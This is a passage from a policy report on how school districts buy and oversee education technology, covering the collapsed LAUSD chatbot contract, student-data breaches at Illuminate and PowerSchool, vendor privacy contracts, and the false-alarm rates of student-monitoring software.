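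These counts show how much evidence exists, not how officials weigh it. The shortage of evidence does limit how much it can have influenced purchases, because a committee comparing three products without studies has to decide on other grounds, such as what other districts say. In Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, warned leaders against relying on word-of-mouth recommendations. Officials can learn from a colleague's recommendation whether a vendor is responsive, but they learn little about whether students learned more than they would have without the product.

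### The iPads of 2013

The Los Angeles school district, the country's second largest, has twice undertaken a large project with new technology that ended in an FBI investigation. In 2013 it announced that it would give an iPad to each of its roughly 650,000 students, years before most districts supplied a device per child. The board approved a first contract with Apple, worth about $30 million, that June. The tablets came with lessons that the publisher Pearson had not finished writing when the district bought them.

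Problems began with the first deliveries that autumn, when about 300 high school students removed the settings that restricted what they could open. Peetz Stephens and colleagues list larger problems: a slow rollout, little use in classrooms and too little training for teachers. A district can't learn from the price and specifications in a bid whether a teacher with 35 students will find a use for a tablet.

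In August 2014, newly released emails showed that the superintendent, John Deasy, and his deputy had discussed the project with Apple and Pearson before bidding opened. Such early contact can give a vendor an advantage. Deasy halted the contract within days and resigned in October, denying that he had done anything improper. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and closed the case without charges, and no court found that anyone had rigged the bid.

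### The chatbot called Ed

Ten years after the iPads, the same district wanted a chatbot to act as a personal assistant to students and parents. Wikipedia's article *Ed (chatbot)* dates the request for proposals to 17 February 2023. The district considered three companies, AllHere, Afirma and Kokomo 24/7, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails*. In June the board approved a five-year, $6.2 million contract with AllHere.

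AllHere, a small Boston company, had until then mainly sold schools a text-messaging system that nudged families about absences, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*. The district told the education news site EdSource that it had run a "rigorous and competitive" process and had to build a chatbot from scratch because no existing product did what it wanted. That may well be true, and it means the committee had no finished chatbot to test. It could compare the companies' plans, prices and past work, but AllHere's past work was mostly on a simpler kind of product.

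Superintendent Alberto Carvalho unveiled the chatbot, a smiling cartoon sun named Ed, on 20 March 2024. He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. The district later described a much smaller trial with a sample of students and parents at a few schools. That June, AllHere furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees and its chief executive left. The district switched off the chatbot on 14 June but kept the web portal that came with it.

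By then Los Angeles had paid about $3 million in the first year of a five-year contract, nearly half its total value. The district stopped payment on a pending invoice and has said it received the services it paid for, but that is hard to confirm. Keierleber and Moore (2026) report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that they requested the bids, invoices and evaluations in September 2024, and that a district paralegal wrote seventeen months later to ask whether they still wanted the records.

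Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineering director, also complained to reporters that the chatbot put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it, shared it unnecessarily with other companies and sent seven of every eight requests to servers abroad, against district rules. In *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*, Keierleber (2024) reported that Whiteley had supplied source code showing that requests were processed abroad, and that the district's inspector general had interviewed him. His claims remain allegations. As of March 2026, the inspector general had published nothing about AllHere, and neither had a task force that Carvalho had expected to finish in about three months.

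Better financial checks might not have saved the project. The district said it had seen no warning signs about AllHere's solvency. According to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, federal prosecutors allege that the company's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, took nearly $10 million from investors by lying about its revenue. If so, investors with their own money at stake missed the problem too. AllHere's lack of experience with AI was easier to see, and a small paid trial before the five-year contract would have tested the company's ability at much lower cost.

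### What prosecutors allege, and against whom

On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a sales consultant who had represented AllHere. People who had seen the warrant for the Los Angeles searches said it concerned AllHere (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026, *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office*). The board placed Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches. He resigned on 21 June (Blume, 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*).

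| Person | What authorities allege publicly | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Joanna Smith-Griffin, founder of AllHere | She defrauded the company's investors | Faces charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft; pleaded not guilty; case unresolved as of March 2026 |
| Alberto Carvalho, former superintendent | Nothing | No charges; denies wrongdoing; investigation still open when he resigned |
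| Debra Kerr, consultant | Nothing | No charges |

The indictment concerns alleged fraud against investors, not the school contract (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors and Smith-Griffin's lawyers were discussing a resolution in 2025, but the court file showed no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026. No charges against Carvalho or Kerr had become public by early December 2026, and no court has found that the district's competition was improper.

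Reporters have questioned what happened before the competition. Kerr and Carvalho had known each other for years, and court records show that she worked to secure the contract. She says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission, which is in dispute. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation from Kerr for a meeting on 18 January 2023 between AllHere's chief executive and senior district staff, but could not confirm that the meeting took place. Carvalho has said he played no part in choosing AllHere.

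If Wikipedia's date for the request is right, the meeting would have happened a month too early to break the district's cone of silence rule, at least as the rule now reads. Officials normally talk to vendors before writing a request because they need to learn what products exist and what they cost. The risk is that a vendor can help shape the requirements during these talks, and a scoring committee cannot remove that advantage later.

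### An alleged scheme inside the scoring committee

Another Los Angeles case concerns the scoring itself. In March 2026, the county's district attorney charged Hong "Grace" Peng, a former technology manager at the school district, and Gautham Sampath, whom the district calls the chief executive of the contractor Innive. Both face charges of money laundering and having a financial interest in a public contract, and both have pleaded not guilty. The school district is also suing them and Innive to recover $22 million.

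According to the lawsuit, Peng gave Innive her highest score, certified that she had no financial ties to it, and then approved extra work as the company sent her more than $3 million through intermediaries. Blume (2026) notes in *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* that the case is unrelated to the searches of Carvalho's home and office. Sampath's lawyer has said his client provided the services fully and competently.

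If the allegations are true, the required forms did little good because the person signing them lied. The case began in 2022, about four years after the first suspect score, when a former district employee who had gone to work for Innive mentioned Peng's role to a member of the district's technology staff at a conference. A second scorer or an outside auditor might have noticed sooner, although Innive did deliver work and a single generous score is not obvious evidence of a crime.

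### New York's purchases under $25,000

Even an honest and careful citywide competition doesn't cover the products that schools buy on their own. New York City's principals can contract directly with a vendor for smaller purchases, but for larger ones they generally have to use a company that already holds a citywide contract. If each of the city's 1,600 schools bought one $24,000 product without a citywide competition, together they would spend $38.4 million, more than six times the value of the AllHere contract.

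When New York City restricted student-facing AI in September 2026, it also tightened oversight of smaller technology purchases. As officials lifted a nearly two-month freeze on new education technology purchases, they told principals that every new request under $25,000 would need an additional review by the Education Department's technology, legal and contracts teams, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*. A deputy chancellor warned that the reviews would take some time.

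The change closes only part of the gap. A teacher who opens a free account makes no purchase request, so the reviewers will not see the account. They may not examine how an AI tutor talks to a 12-year-old, because their expertise is in security, law and contracts. A slow review may also push schools towards free products. The city could check this by comparing the number of free accounts that students open on school devices before and after the change.

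Officials also lacked a clear view of AI in schools despite having citywide contracts. The city said it was disabling AI features in 38 centrally contracted products but did not name them all. The mayor's education adviser said one was the digital version of a Houghton Mifflin Harcourt reading curriculum. The company replied that its elementary reading curriculum, Into Reading, contained no student-facing AI. Chalkbeat also reported that officials had little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

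### Are these cases typical?

The Los Angeles cases are unusually large and ended unusually badly. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the district's outsourcing, counted $10 billion in contracts that Los Angeles had approved since 2022. AllHere's share was about 0.06 percent. Reporters tend to investigate contracts that collapse and rarely write at length about products that work, such as a reliable gradebook.

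The typical purchase is smaller and gets less scrutiny. According to THE Journal's *K–12 Institutions Struggling to Manage More Digital Tools* (2023), districts used an average of 2,591 digital tools in 2022–23. That is far too many to put out to bid one by one. Fraud is probably rare among these products. It is likely more common for a district to pay for a licence that few students use, or for students to use a product for years without anyone learning whether it helps.

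Miami-Dade hired the same vendor, AllHere, in 2022 for about $1.8 million. Carvalho had left for Los Angeles by then, but the bidding began while he was still in charge. Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy* quotes testimony that the chatbot worked and had more than 3,000 users before the company folded. District staff learned of AllHere's furloughs on 18 June 2024 and blocked the vendor three days later. They held back a final payment of about $200,000, and after a hearing, the district moved to bar AllHere from its contracts for three years.

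Miami-Dade bought a narrower product than Los Angeles did, got two years of service and left in an orderly way. It still paid about $1.6 million and had no way to reach the chatbot's users afterwards, so the purchase was at best half a success. The district bought the chatbot to improve attendance, but the testimony includes user counts without showing whether attendance improved.

The Los Angeles school district's student records system was a disaster when it opened in 2014, Blume writes, but district staff and contractors gradually made it work, at considerable cost, and schools still use it. A district has more reason to keep paying for software it needs every day than for a chatbot that few people have used.

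### What to expect when districts buy AI tutors

Most AI tools will probably reach students through small purchases, free accounts and additions to existing contracts, without separate competitive bidding. Large districts will seek bids for the most expensive AI tutors, and those contracts may cover many children, so the share of tools that go through bidding could be quite different from the share of students who use them. A district could check this prediction by publishing a list of the AI tools its students use and how each came into use.

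Where districts do hold competitions, they will ask about AI in their requests, and vendors will answer in writing, describing their safeguards and supplying a logic model. This resembles the yearly CIPA form, except that the vendor makes the statement instead of the district. A stronger request would give points for the results of a test the vendor did not run. In a sample of 100 requests for AI tutors from 2027, fewer than ten would probably do so, judging by the purchasing record.

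Evidence that AI tools help students learn will be harder to get than it was for older software, because a good study takes a school year or more and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the study appears. Districts will then have to judge whether the results still apply. Short trials can help. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology leadership at George Washington University, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should test a tool with a small group, gather the users' views and take public comment before a wider rollout. Los Angeles, by contrast, announced Ed for 55,000 students on its first day.

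Some vendors will also go out of business. Many AI tutors come from young companies that depend on investors, and a district cannot easily tell which of these companies will last five years. A district would limit its losses by paying in stages, for work that staff have seen students use.

Shared contracts could improve purchasing more than any other change described here. If one large district or a state thoroughly tested a tutor and published the results, hundreds of small districts could buy it through a shared contract and benefit from testing they could not afford on their own. Without that test, the same contract would put an unexamined tutor into hundreds of districts.

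## Vendor contracts, data breaches and liability

Once a district signs with a vendor, its power over the company comes mostly from the contract. The main document for student data is usually a data privacy agreement, which limits what the vendor may do with the data and sets security requirements. Few districts had strong terms in 2013, but many more do now. It is much less clear whether anyone checks that vendors comply.

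### What a contract can require

Suppose a district licenses an AI tutor for seventh-grade maths. The contract's data terms list what the vendor may collect, what it may use the data for and when it must delete it. The security terms might require encryption and multi-factor authentication, which means the vendor's staff must log in with a password and a second proof of identity. An audit clause lets the district inspect the vendor's security or read an outside auditor's report. A breach clause sets a deadline for the vendor to tell the district that an intruder has reached its data.

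In an indemnity clause, the vendor promises to cover certain losses, such as the district's legal costs if parents sue. Vendors often try to cap that promise at a year's fees, so a district that pays $20,000 for a tutor might recover no more than $20,000 after a far more expensive breach. An indemnity from a bankrupt company like AllHere is worth very little. A termination clause lets the district end the contract, usually after giving the vendor time to fix the problem, and covers what happens to the data. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* terms, for example, the company returns a departing district's data on request and deletes its own copies within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

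A district can enforce a contract term only if it learns that the vendor has broken it. Staff will notice if a program stops working, but they can't see whether the vendor closed a former employee's account. An audit could reveal that, but few small districts have anyone qualified to conduct one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* warns that AI contracts can limit audit rights.

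### The contracts of 2013

*Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools* (Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues, 2013), from Fordham Law School, was the first detailed study of these contracts. It examined how districts handed student data to cloud services, which store and process data on a company's servers. The researchers asked 54 urban, suburban and rural districts for their vendor contracts, privacy and computer-use policies, and notices to parents, according to Education Week (2014).

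Ninety-five percent of the districts used cloud services (HuffPost's *The Pros and Cons of Schools Using the Cloud*). Fewer than 25% of the agreements specified why the district was disclosing student information, and fewer than 7% restricted vendors from selling it or using it for marketing, according to EdSurge's *District Contracts with Online Vendors Lack Transparency and Security* (2013). Only a quarter of the districts told parents about the services, and a fifth had no policy on using them.

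The reasons for this are partly financial. AVNetwork's *Most School Districts Don’t Protect Student Data in the Cloud, Study Says* notes that 27% of the agreements covered free services, and Reidenberg and colleagues suspected that those vendors made their money from the data. A district also can't withhold payment from a vendor whose service is free.

*Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools* compared contracts with a checklist of legal duties and privacy norms. It did not measure what vendors did, and it expressly says it is not a compliance audit. A vendor whose contract does not ban selling data may never have sold any. The sample was also small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain why more than nine in ten agreements lacked a basic restriction.

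### Shared agreements

Thousands of districts were each negotiating with the same companies, and the small ones did it badly. CPO Magazine describes districts that had one or two employees handling technology, purchasing and security, but the same legal duties as districts with their own lawyers. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts, state groups and vendors, offered districts standard contracts instead. It released a national model in 2020, partly because vendors and schools had struggled to combine the clauses that federal and state laws require (Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*).

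The model's most useful feature for small districts is the "general offer of terms", in which a vendor offers other districts the terms it negotiated with one district. In Wilson Language's *Colorado DPA Acadience* (2026), the original district is Delta County. Another district that buys the product can get the same privacy terms by signing a one-page form and notifying the vendor. That district doesn't need a lawyer, but its protection lasts only as long as Delta County's agreement.

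The Student Data Privacy Consortium lists participating districts in 40 states, and EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* reports that more than 222,000 standard agreements have been signed since 2016. That is about 17 for each regular district in the country, while the average district uses nearly 3,000 digital tools a year. The comparison is crude because many tools collect no student data and some of the agreements have expired. But even a district with many more agreements than average probably has none for most of the tools its students use.

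The number of agreements also doesn't measure whether vendors obey them. A company can sign the same form with 500 districts without any of them inspecting its servers, and each district may assume that another has done so.

### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sells software that tracks students' grades, attendance and behaviour. Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder* reports that the company reaches more than 17 million students in over 5,200 districts. In late December 2021, a hacker used a former employee's credentials to log in to the company's cloud databases (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Settles with Illuminate for Data Breach of 10M Students* (2025)). According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the hacker accessed the personal data of 10.1 million students.

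Particle.news' *FTC Proposes Order Forcing Data Deletion and Security Overhaul at Illuminate* summarizes the FTC's complaint. The agency alleges that Illuminate stored students' records unencrypted until January 2022, lacked basic limits on who could open them, did little to watch for intruders, and failed to act on outsiders' warnings about serious weaknesses, the earliest from January 2020. The company noticed the intrusion in January 2022 but allegedly took nearly two years to tell some of the affected districts.

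Districts had few ways to find this out. They could have demanded the outside security reports, if their contracts gave them that right and they knew to ask. After the breach they could cancel their contracts, and New York City told its schools to stop using Illuminate's products. Cancelling protects future students but can't retrieve data that a hacker has already copied.

The penalties came from governments. In November 2025, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate, or about 50 cents for each student affected nationwide. The FTC proposed its own order that December. Its main terms, listed in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025), require Illuminate to run a security programme, delete data it does not need and follow a public schedule for deleting the rest. The order included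 no fine because the FTC can generally seek one only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, such as the COPPA rule.

The FTC finalized the order in June 2026, four and a half years after the breach. It had tightened the order's limits on data collection after public comments, including some from the privacy group EPIC (EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026)). The order will last ten years rather than the FTC's usual twenty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*.

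### PowerSchool

PowerSchool runs the main student records system for thousands of districts in the United States and Canada. In December 2024, an attacker used a stolen password to enter the company's customer support portal, which did not require a second proof of identity. The attacker then used a maintenance tool in the portal to copy student and teacher records from one district's system after another.

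PowerSchool learned of the theft on 28 December 2024, when the attacker demanded a ransom, and told districts on 7 January 2025. American prosecutors said the theft affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The attacker claimed to have taken data from 6,505 districts, though that number may be unreliable.

PowerSchool paid the ransom. Extortionists later demanded money directly from school boards, including those in Toronto and neighbouring Peel Region, according to *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach*, an article posted by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. A court sentenced the attacker, a 19-year-old from Massachusetts, to four years in prison. Texas's attorney general sued PowerSchool in September 2025 over its security claims. The Memphis school district also sued, alleging breach of contract among other things, in one of the few attempts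 by a district to enforce its own contract terms in court.

A contract with a 72-hour notice clause would have required PowerSchool to tell the other districts by 31 December. They would have gained a week to warn families, but the attacker already had the records. A clause requiring multi-factor authentication would have addressed the actual weakness, provided that someone confirmed the company had turned it on.

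### What the Canadian commissioners found

The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta investigated the schools as well as the vendor, so their November 2025 reports give an unusually good view of the schools' side. The breach affected more than 50 schools and school boards in the two provinces and over 5.2 million people, according to Torkin Manes' *New Privacy Pressure on Schools after Joint Investigation*.

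According to FIPA, both investigations found that some or all of the boards had no adequate plan for responding to a breach, had left certain privacy and security provisions out of their PowerSchool contracts, and had no policies for overseeing the company's safeguards. These boards had a paid contract with a well-known company for their most important software, and many had much larger staffs than a typical American district. If they did not monitor PowerSchool, small districts are unlikely to monitor less important software such as a maths tutor.

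Play 103.7, a Canadian radio station, reported that the commissioners told the boards to renegotiate their contracts, oversee the vendor's security and allow remote access to student records only when needed. The advice on remote access is the easiest to follow and would probably have stopped this attack at any board that had followed it, because the attacker got in through the remote access used by support staff. The commissioners also urged the provincial governments to use their buying power on the boards' behalf, evidently because they doubted that a single board could win many concessions from PowerSchool.

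Central purchasing does not fully solve the problem either. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador (2026) investigated a provincial department's handling of the same breach and noted that the damage reached far beyond current students and teachers. Some of the stolen records were old, and an enforced deletion rule would have left less to steal.

Canada's federal regulator was more lenient with PowerSchool. In July 2025, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) ended its investigation because of the steps the company had taken and its voluntary promises to improve security, including better monitoring tools. The office said it would check that PowerSchool kept those promises. This approach may improve security sooner than a long legal fight would, but it did not compensate anyone.

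### Can a school consent for parents?

All of these contracts assume that the district had the authority to agree to them. For children under 13, that authority comes from the FTC's guidance on school consent, which covers only educational uses. Companies have tried to extend that authority. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, parents sued the maker of a widely used practice program over its collection of children's data. IXL argued that the parents had to take their claims to private arbitration because their schools had accepted terms of service requiring it. The trial court disagreed, and IXL appealed. The FTC filed a brief supporting the parents, arguing that COPPA does not make a school the parents' agent for agreeing to arbitration.

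Vendors have a practical case for letting schools consent on parents' behalf. A teacher can't collect 150 permission slips for every new app, and children whose parents never answer would miss the lesson. Schools also make many other decisions in parents' place every day. But agreeing that a child may use a maths program is quite different from giving up the family's right to go to court, especially when the parents never saw the terms and the law requires the child to attend school. The vendors' argument therefore seems stronger for ordinary data collection in a lesson, while the parents' seems stronger for arbitration.

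In 2024 the FTC proposed adding an exception for schools to the COPPA rule, but it left the exception out of the final amendments in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to the FERPA regulations. School consent therefore still rests on guidance. The amended rule does forbid companies to keep children's data indefinitely, and it requires them to have a written security programme and retention policy. These duties bind a vendor regardless of its contract with the district, but they cover only children under 13.

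Fines under COPPA have had mixed results. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, a classroom messaging platform, of using children's data for advertising and leaving schools to handle parental consent. The settlement set a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay.

### Evolv and false safety claims

Vendors make promises about children's physical safety as well as their data. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies, which makes AI-powered weapons scanners, had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and outperform metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and over 800 schools in 40 states used its scanners.

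The complaint describes a school where, in October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The district could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, as it could with web filters, but Evolv's marketing had implied that it could avoid this tradeoff.

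The FTC settlement, which a federal court entered in December 2024, requires Evolv to have "competent and reliable evidence" for its claims. It also let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

Evolv paid no money. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the settlement but objected to the cancellation right, which she thought the FTC had no power to create (Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

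According to Evolv (2025), 60 of the 65 education customers that could cancel their contracts kept them. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, report that the FTC settlement excluded schools that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days or bought 15 or more. Their publisher's affiliate owned Evolv shares, which makes their enthusiasm for the product less credible, but they obtained useful records. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, about one for every 272 alerts.

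Administrators still had reasons to keep their contracts. The scanners found real weapons and probably led some students to leave theirs at home. Alexandria, Virginia, recorded 71% fewer weapons-related incidents during its pilot, though without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the drop the scanners caused. Cancelling would also have left a school without a scanner until it bought another, and one Dorchester email read, "Doing nothing was NOT an option."

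This kind of liability is limited because a company can reduce its exposure by claiming less. The FTC acted against Evolv's claims about its scanners, not how well they worked. A vendor that advertises an AI tutor as "safe for every child" takes a legal risk that a vendor promising "safety-focused design" mostly avoids, even if the two tutors are equally bad at handling a distressed student.

### Contracts that cover what an AI does

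Most data privacy agreements would not help a district if its AI tutor kept a child's conversation secure but gave the child dangerous advice. A newer agreement, the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), tries to cover both privacy and safety. It is a contract between AI companies and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training academy that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, created with money from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft signed it in September 2026 and Anthropic signed in November.

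Some of its security terms match the failures described above. Vendors must cut off departing employees' access within 24 hours, which would have closed the account that the Illuminate hacker used, and require multi-factor authentication for staff who can reach school data. The terms on behaviour are newer and looser:

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, violence, sexual content | Evaluate its safeguards, including crisis protocols | How well the safeguards must work |
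| Companionship | Offer no features designed to simulate friendship or foster dependency | Whether a very warm tutor counts |
| False information | Not knowingly design or run a system that produces materially false content | Ordinary errors, if the vendor has reasonable safeguards and corrects significant problems |
| Acting for students | Keep actions outside its own systems off by default | Administrators can turn them on |
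| Product changes | Give notice of material changes and let districts control them | Which model updates are material |

A district that wanted to sue over an AI tutor's bad answer to a suicidal 13-year-old would find few standards here for judging the answer. The ban on companion features is easier to enforce, because a district can see whether a product has them.

Coverage is also narrower than the announcements suggest, because districts have to request the protections. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that the terms will apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's contract with Anthropic makes the protections available to districts "upon request", and districts must also request Microsoft's version. From 1 November 2026, districts can add the terms to a Microsoft agreement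 without renegotiating it, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* fact sheet.

The contract excludes general-purpose products, even when schools license them, though these are what most teenagers use for schoolwork. Anthropic's school product, Claude for Teachers, is for educators only, so the agreement governs what happens when a teacher uploads a student's essay rather than how an AI talks to the student. Anthropic warned in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might violate FERPA (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*).

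Enforcement relies heavily on the vendor's word. Each year, the academy can request a statement, signed by a senior officer, that the company has not trained its models on school data. This closely resembles self-certification under CIPA. Vendors must also hold or be pursuing several outside certifications, and Microsoft does not expect to obtain the one on managing AI until the end of 2027. A district that adopts the terms can terminate if the vendor fails to fix a serious breach, and can seek damages under its own agreement. The promise in the contract to cover legal claims protects the academy and the union, but not the district.

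Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said in a statement that anything short of legally enforceable terms is "simply a wish list". Common Dreams reported that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected that the deal unfairly burdens schools. He said legislators should have set standards that attorneys general and families could enforce. Weingarten also wants the protections in law, so the two partly agree. The contract is better than what most districts could negotiate alone, and it will most help districts that have staff to use it.

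### What to expect from AI contracts

Shared AI terms will probably spread quickly. Districts have already signed hundreds of thousands of standard privacy agreements, the new terms cost them nothing, and a vendor that refuses will look bad beside Microsoft. By the end of 2029, most districts that pay for an AI tutor will probably have a contract that bars training on student data and includes at least some terms on the tutor's behaviour.

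Districts will be slower to check that vendors keep these promises. If researchers then asked 200 randomly chosen districts for proof that they had tested even one of them in the past year, fewer than 20 would probably have any. Evolv's customers offer some hope of a better result. Before relying on the company's scanners, the safety director in Madera, California, had law enforcement officers carry weapons through them. A district can test an AI tutor's behaviour in much the same way, by typing questions into it, but it can't inspect a vendor's servers from a school office. Contract terms on behaviour could therefore be easier to verify than terms on data, if they stated what counts as a passing answer.

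When a vendor fails badly, the penalty will most likely come from the FTC, a state attorney general or a lawsuit by families, often years later. Districts will mainly respond by not renewing the contract. A few may sue, as Memphis did, and if a district won a large judgment in such a case, that would be good reason to expect more from local enforcement.

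## Software that watches students and raises alerts

Most schools now track what individual students do online, although CIPA doesn't require it. Brookings cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used software that monitors student activity. When the software finds signs of danger in a student's writing or browsing, it sends an adult the student's name and the words that raised concern. Several vendors now also scan students' conversations with AI.

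### What the software collects and who sees it

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell student-monitoring software. Twelve scan communications such as emails and documents, 11 track searches and browsing, and 12 monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. Gaggle, for example, scans what students write on a home computer when they are logged in to a school account. Students with no computer of their own get the least privacy, because they use the school's for everything.

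The software usually flags text with a model trained on examples. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), a study by federal health researchers and staff of the monitoring company Bark, describes a neural network trained on millions of posts that human reviewers had read. The network sorts content into categories such as bullying, violence and depression, and separates a student's statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt from milder material, such as a page about self-harm that the student only viewed.

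Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that Gaggle's software sends a screenshot to human reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. If danger seems imminent, the company phones school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the child. The AI Incident Database notes that Gaggle calls its reviewers trained safety professionals, while a lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that it outsources the reviews to contractors. O'Daffer and colleagues found human reviewers at only six of the 14 companies. They did not count Gaggle, so the true number is probably a little higher.

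Some schools send alerts straight to the police. RAND researchers who interviewed school staff wrote in Time that many schools do this on weekends and holidays, when no employee is there to read the alerts. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 37% of teachers whose schools monitor students after hours said the police receive those alerts directly.

### False alarms in district records

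Companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts. The Lawrence school district began using Gaggle in November 2023. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that about 95% of the district's first 188 alerts concerned "questionable content" and nine were urgent. A district leader said alerts that needed no urgent action were cutting into employees' personal time.

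The Associated Press later obtained ten months of the district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. Over 200 of the alerts came from homework. Staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office because the software had flagged their photos for nudity, but the students had kept copies and could show that it was wrong. The district then adjusted the software's settings.

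Roughly 400 of the alerts were not "nonissues," but that count doesn't distinguish suicide plans from minor rule-breaking. It also leaves out students in trouble who never triggered an alert.

In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, or about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students, possibly because they do more creative writing. The principal's office there called in one sophomore over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The workload may still be manageable for each employee. Bryan and Lurye spoke to one Vancouver counsellor who reported receiving three or four alerts a month.

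### Why accurate software raises so many false alarms

Few of the messages students write come from a child in crisis, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a district's students write a million messages in a year, and 100 of them come from children in crisis. If the software detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, staff would receive 90 real alerts and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

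With N messages, C crises, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the calculation is:

share of alerts that are real = dC / (dC + f(N − C))

| Software | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Better detection | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Fewer false positives | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
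| Far fewer false positives | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alerts that are real. Better detection hardly changes that share, but it catches nine more children in crisis, which matters a great deal. If staff spend 20 minutes on each alert, they will spend about 3,400 hours a year on alerts from the original software, more than one and a half full-time jobs, and 63 hours on alerts from the last version. A district can also get fewer false alarms by making the same software less sensitive, but the software will then miss more crises.

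Human reviewers help too. If they discarded 95% of the false alarms in the table's third row and passed on 95% of the real alerts, 63% of the alerts that reached the school would be real. They would also dismiss four or five real crises.

The Lawrence figures fit this pattern. Sumner and colleagues counted an average of about 2,300 emails, searches and other actions for each comparison student over up to ten months. At that rate, a district of 10,000 students, roughly the size of Lawrence, would produce 23 million actions. About 800 false alarms would then mean that Gaggle and its reviewers wrongly flagged only one action in 29,000, yet two-thirds of the alerts were false. This estimate is rough because the activity counts come from another company's product several years earlier.

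Districts therefore need to ask what a vendor means by "accuracy". Sumner and colleagues give a figure above 95% for Bark's severe alerts about suicide and self-harm. If it means that 95% of those alerts are correct, the result is excellent. If it means that the model sorts 95% of all messages correctly, the model could be nearly useless, because in the example above a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time. In either case, the company's reviewers checked the alerts by reading text, and nobody followed up with the students.

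### What happens to students after an alert

An alert can lead to counselling or to punishment. In a survey reported by Education Week (2022), 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had helped identify students for discipline, and 54% said it had connected students with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. *Hidden Harms*, which describes the same survey, reports that 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contacting students. These figures measure how many teachers knew of each outcome, not how often it happened, so they cannot show that punishment is more common than help.

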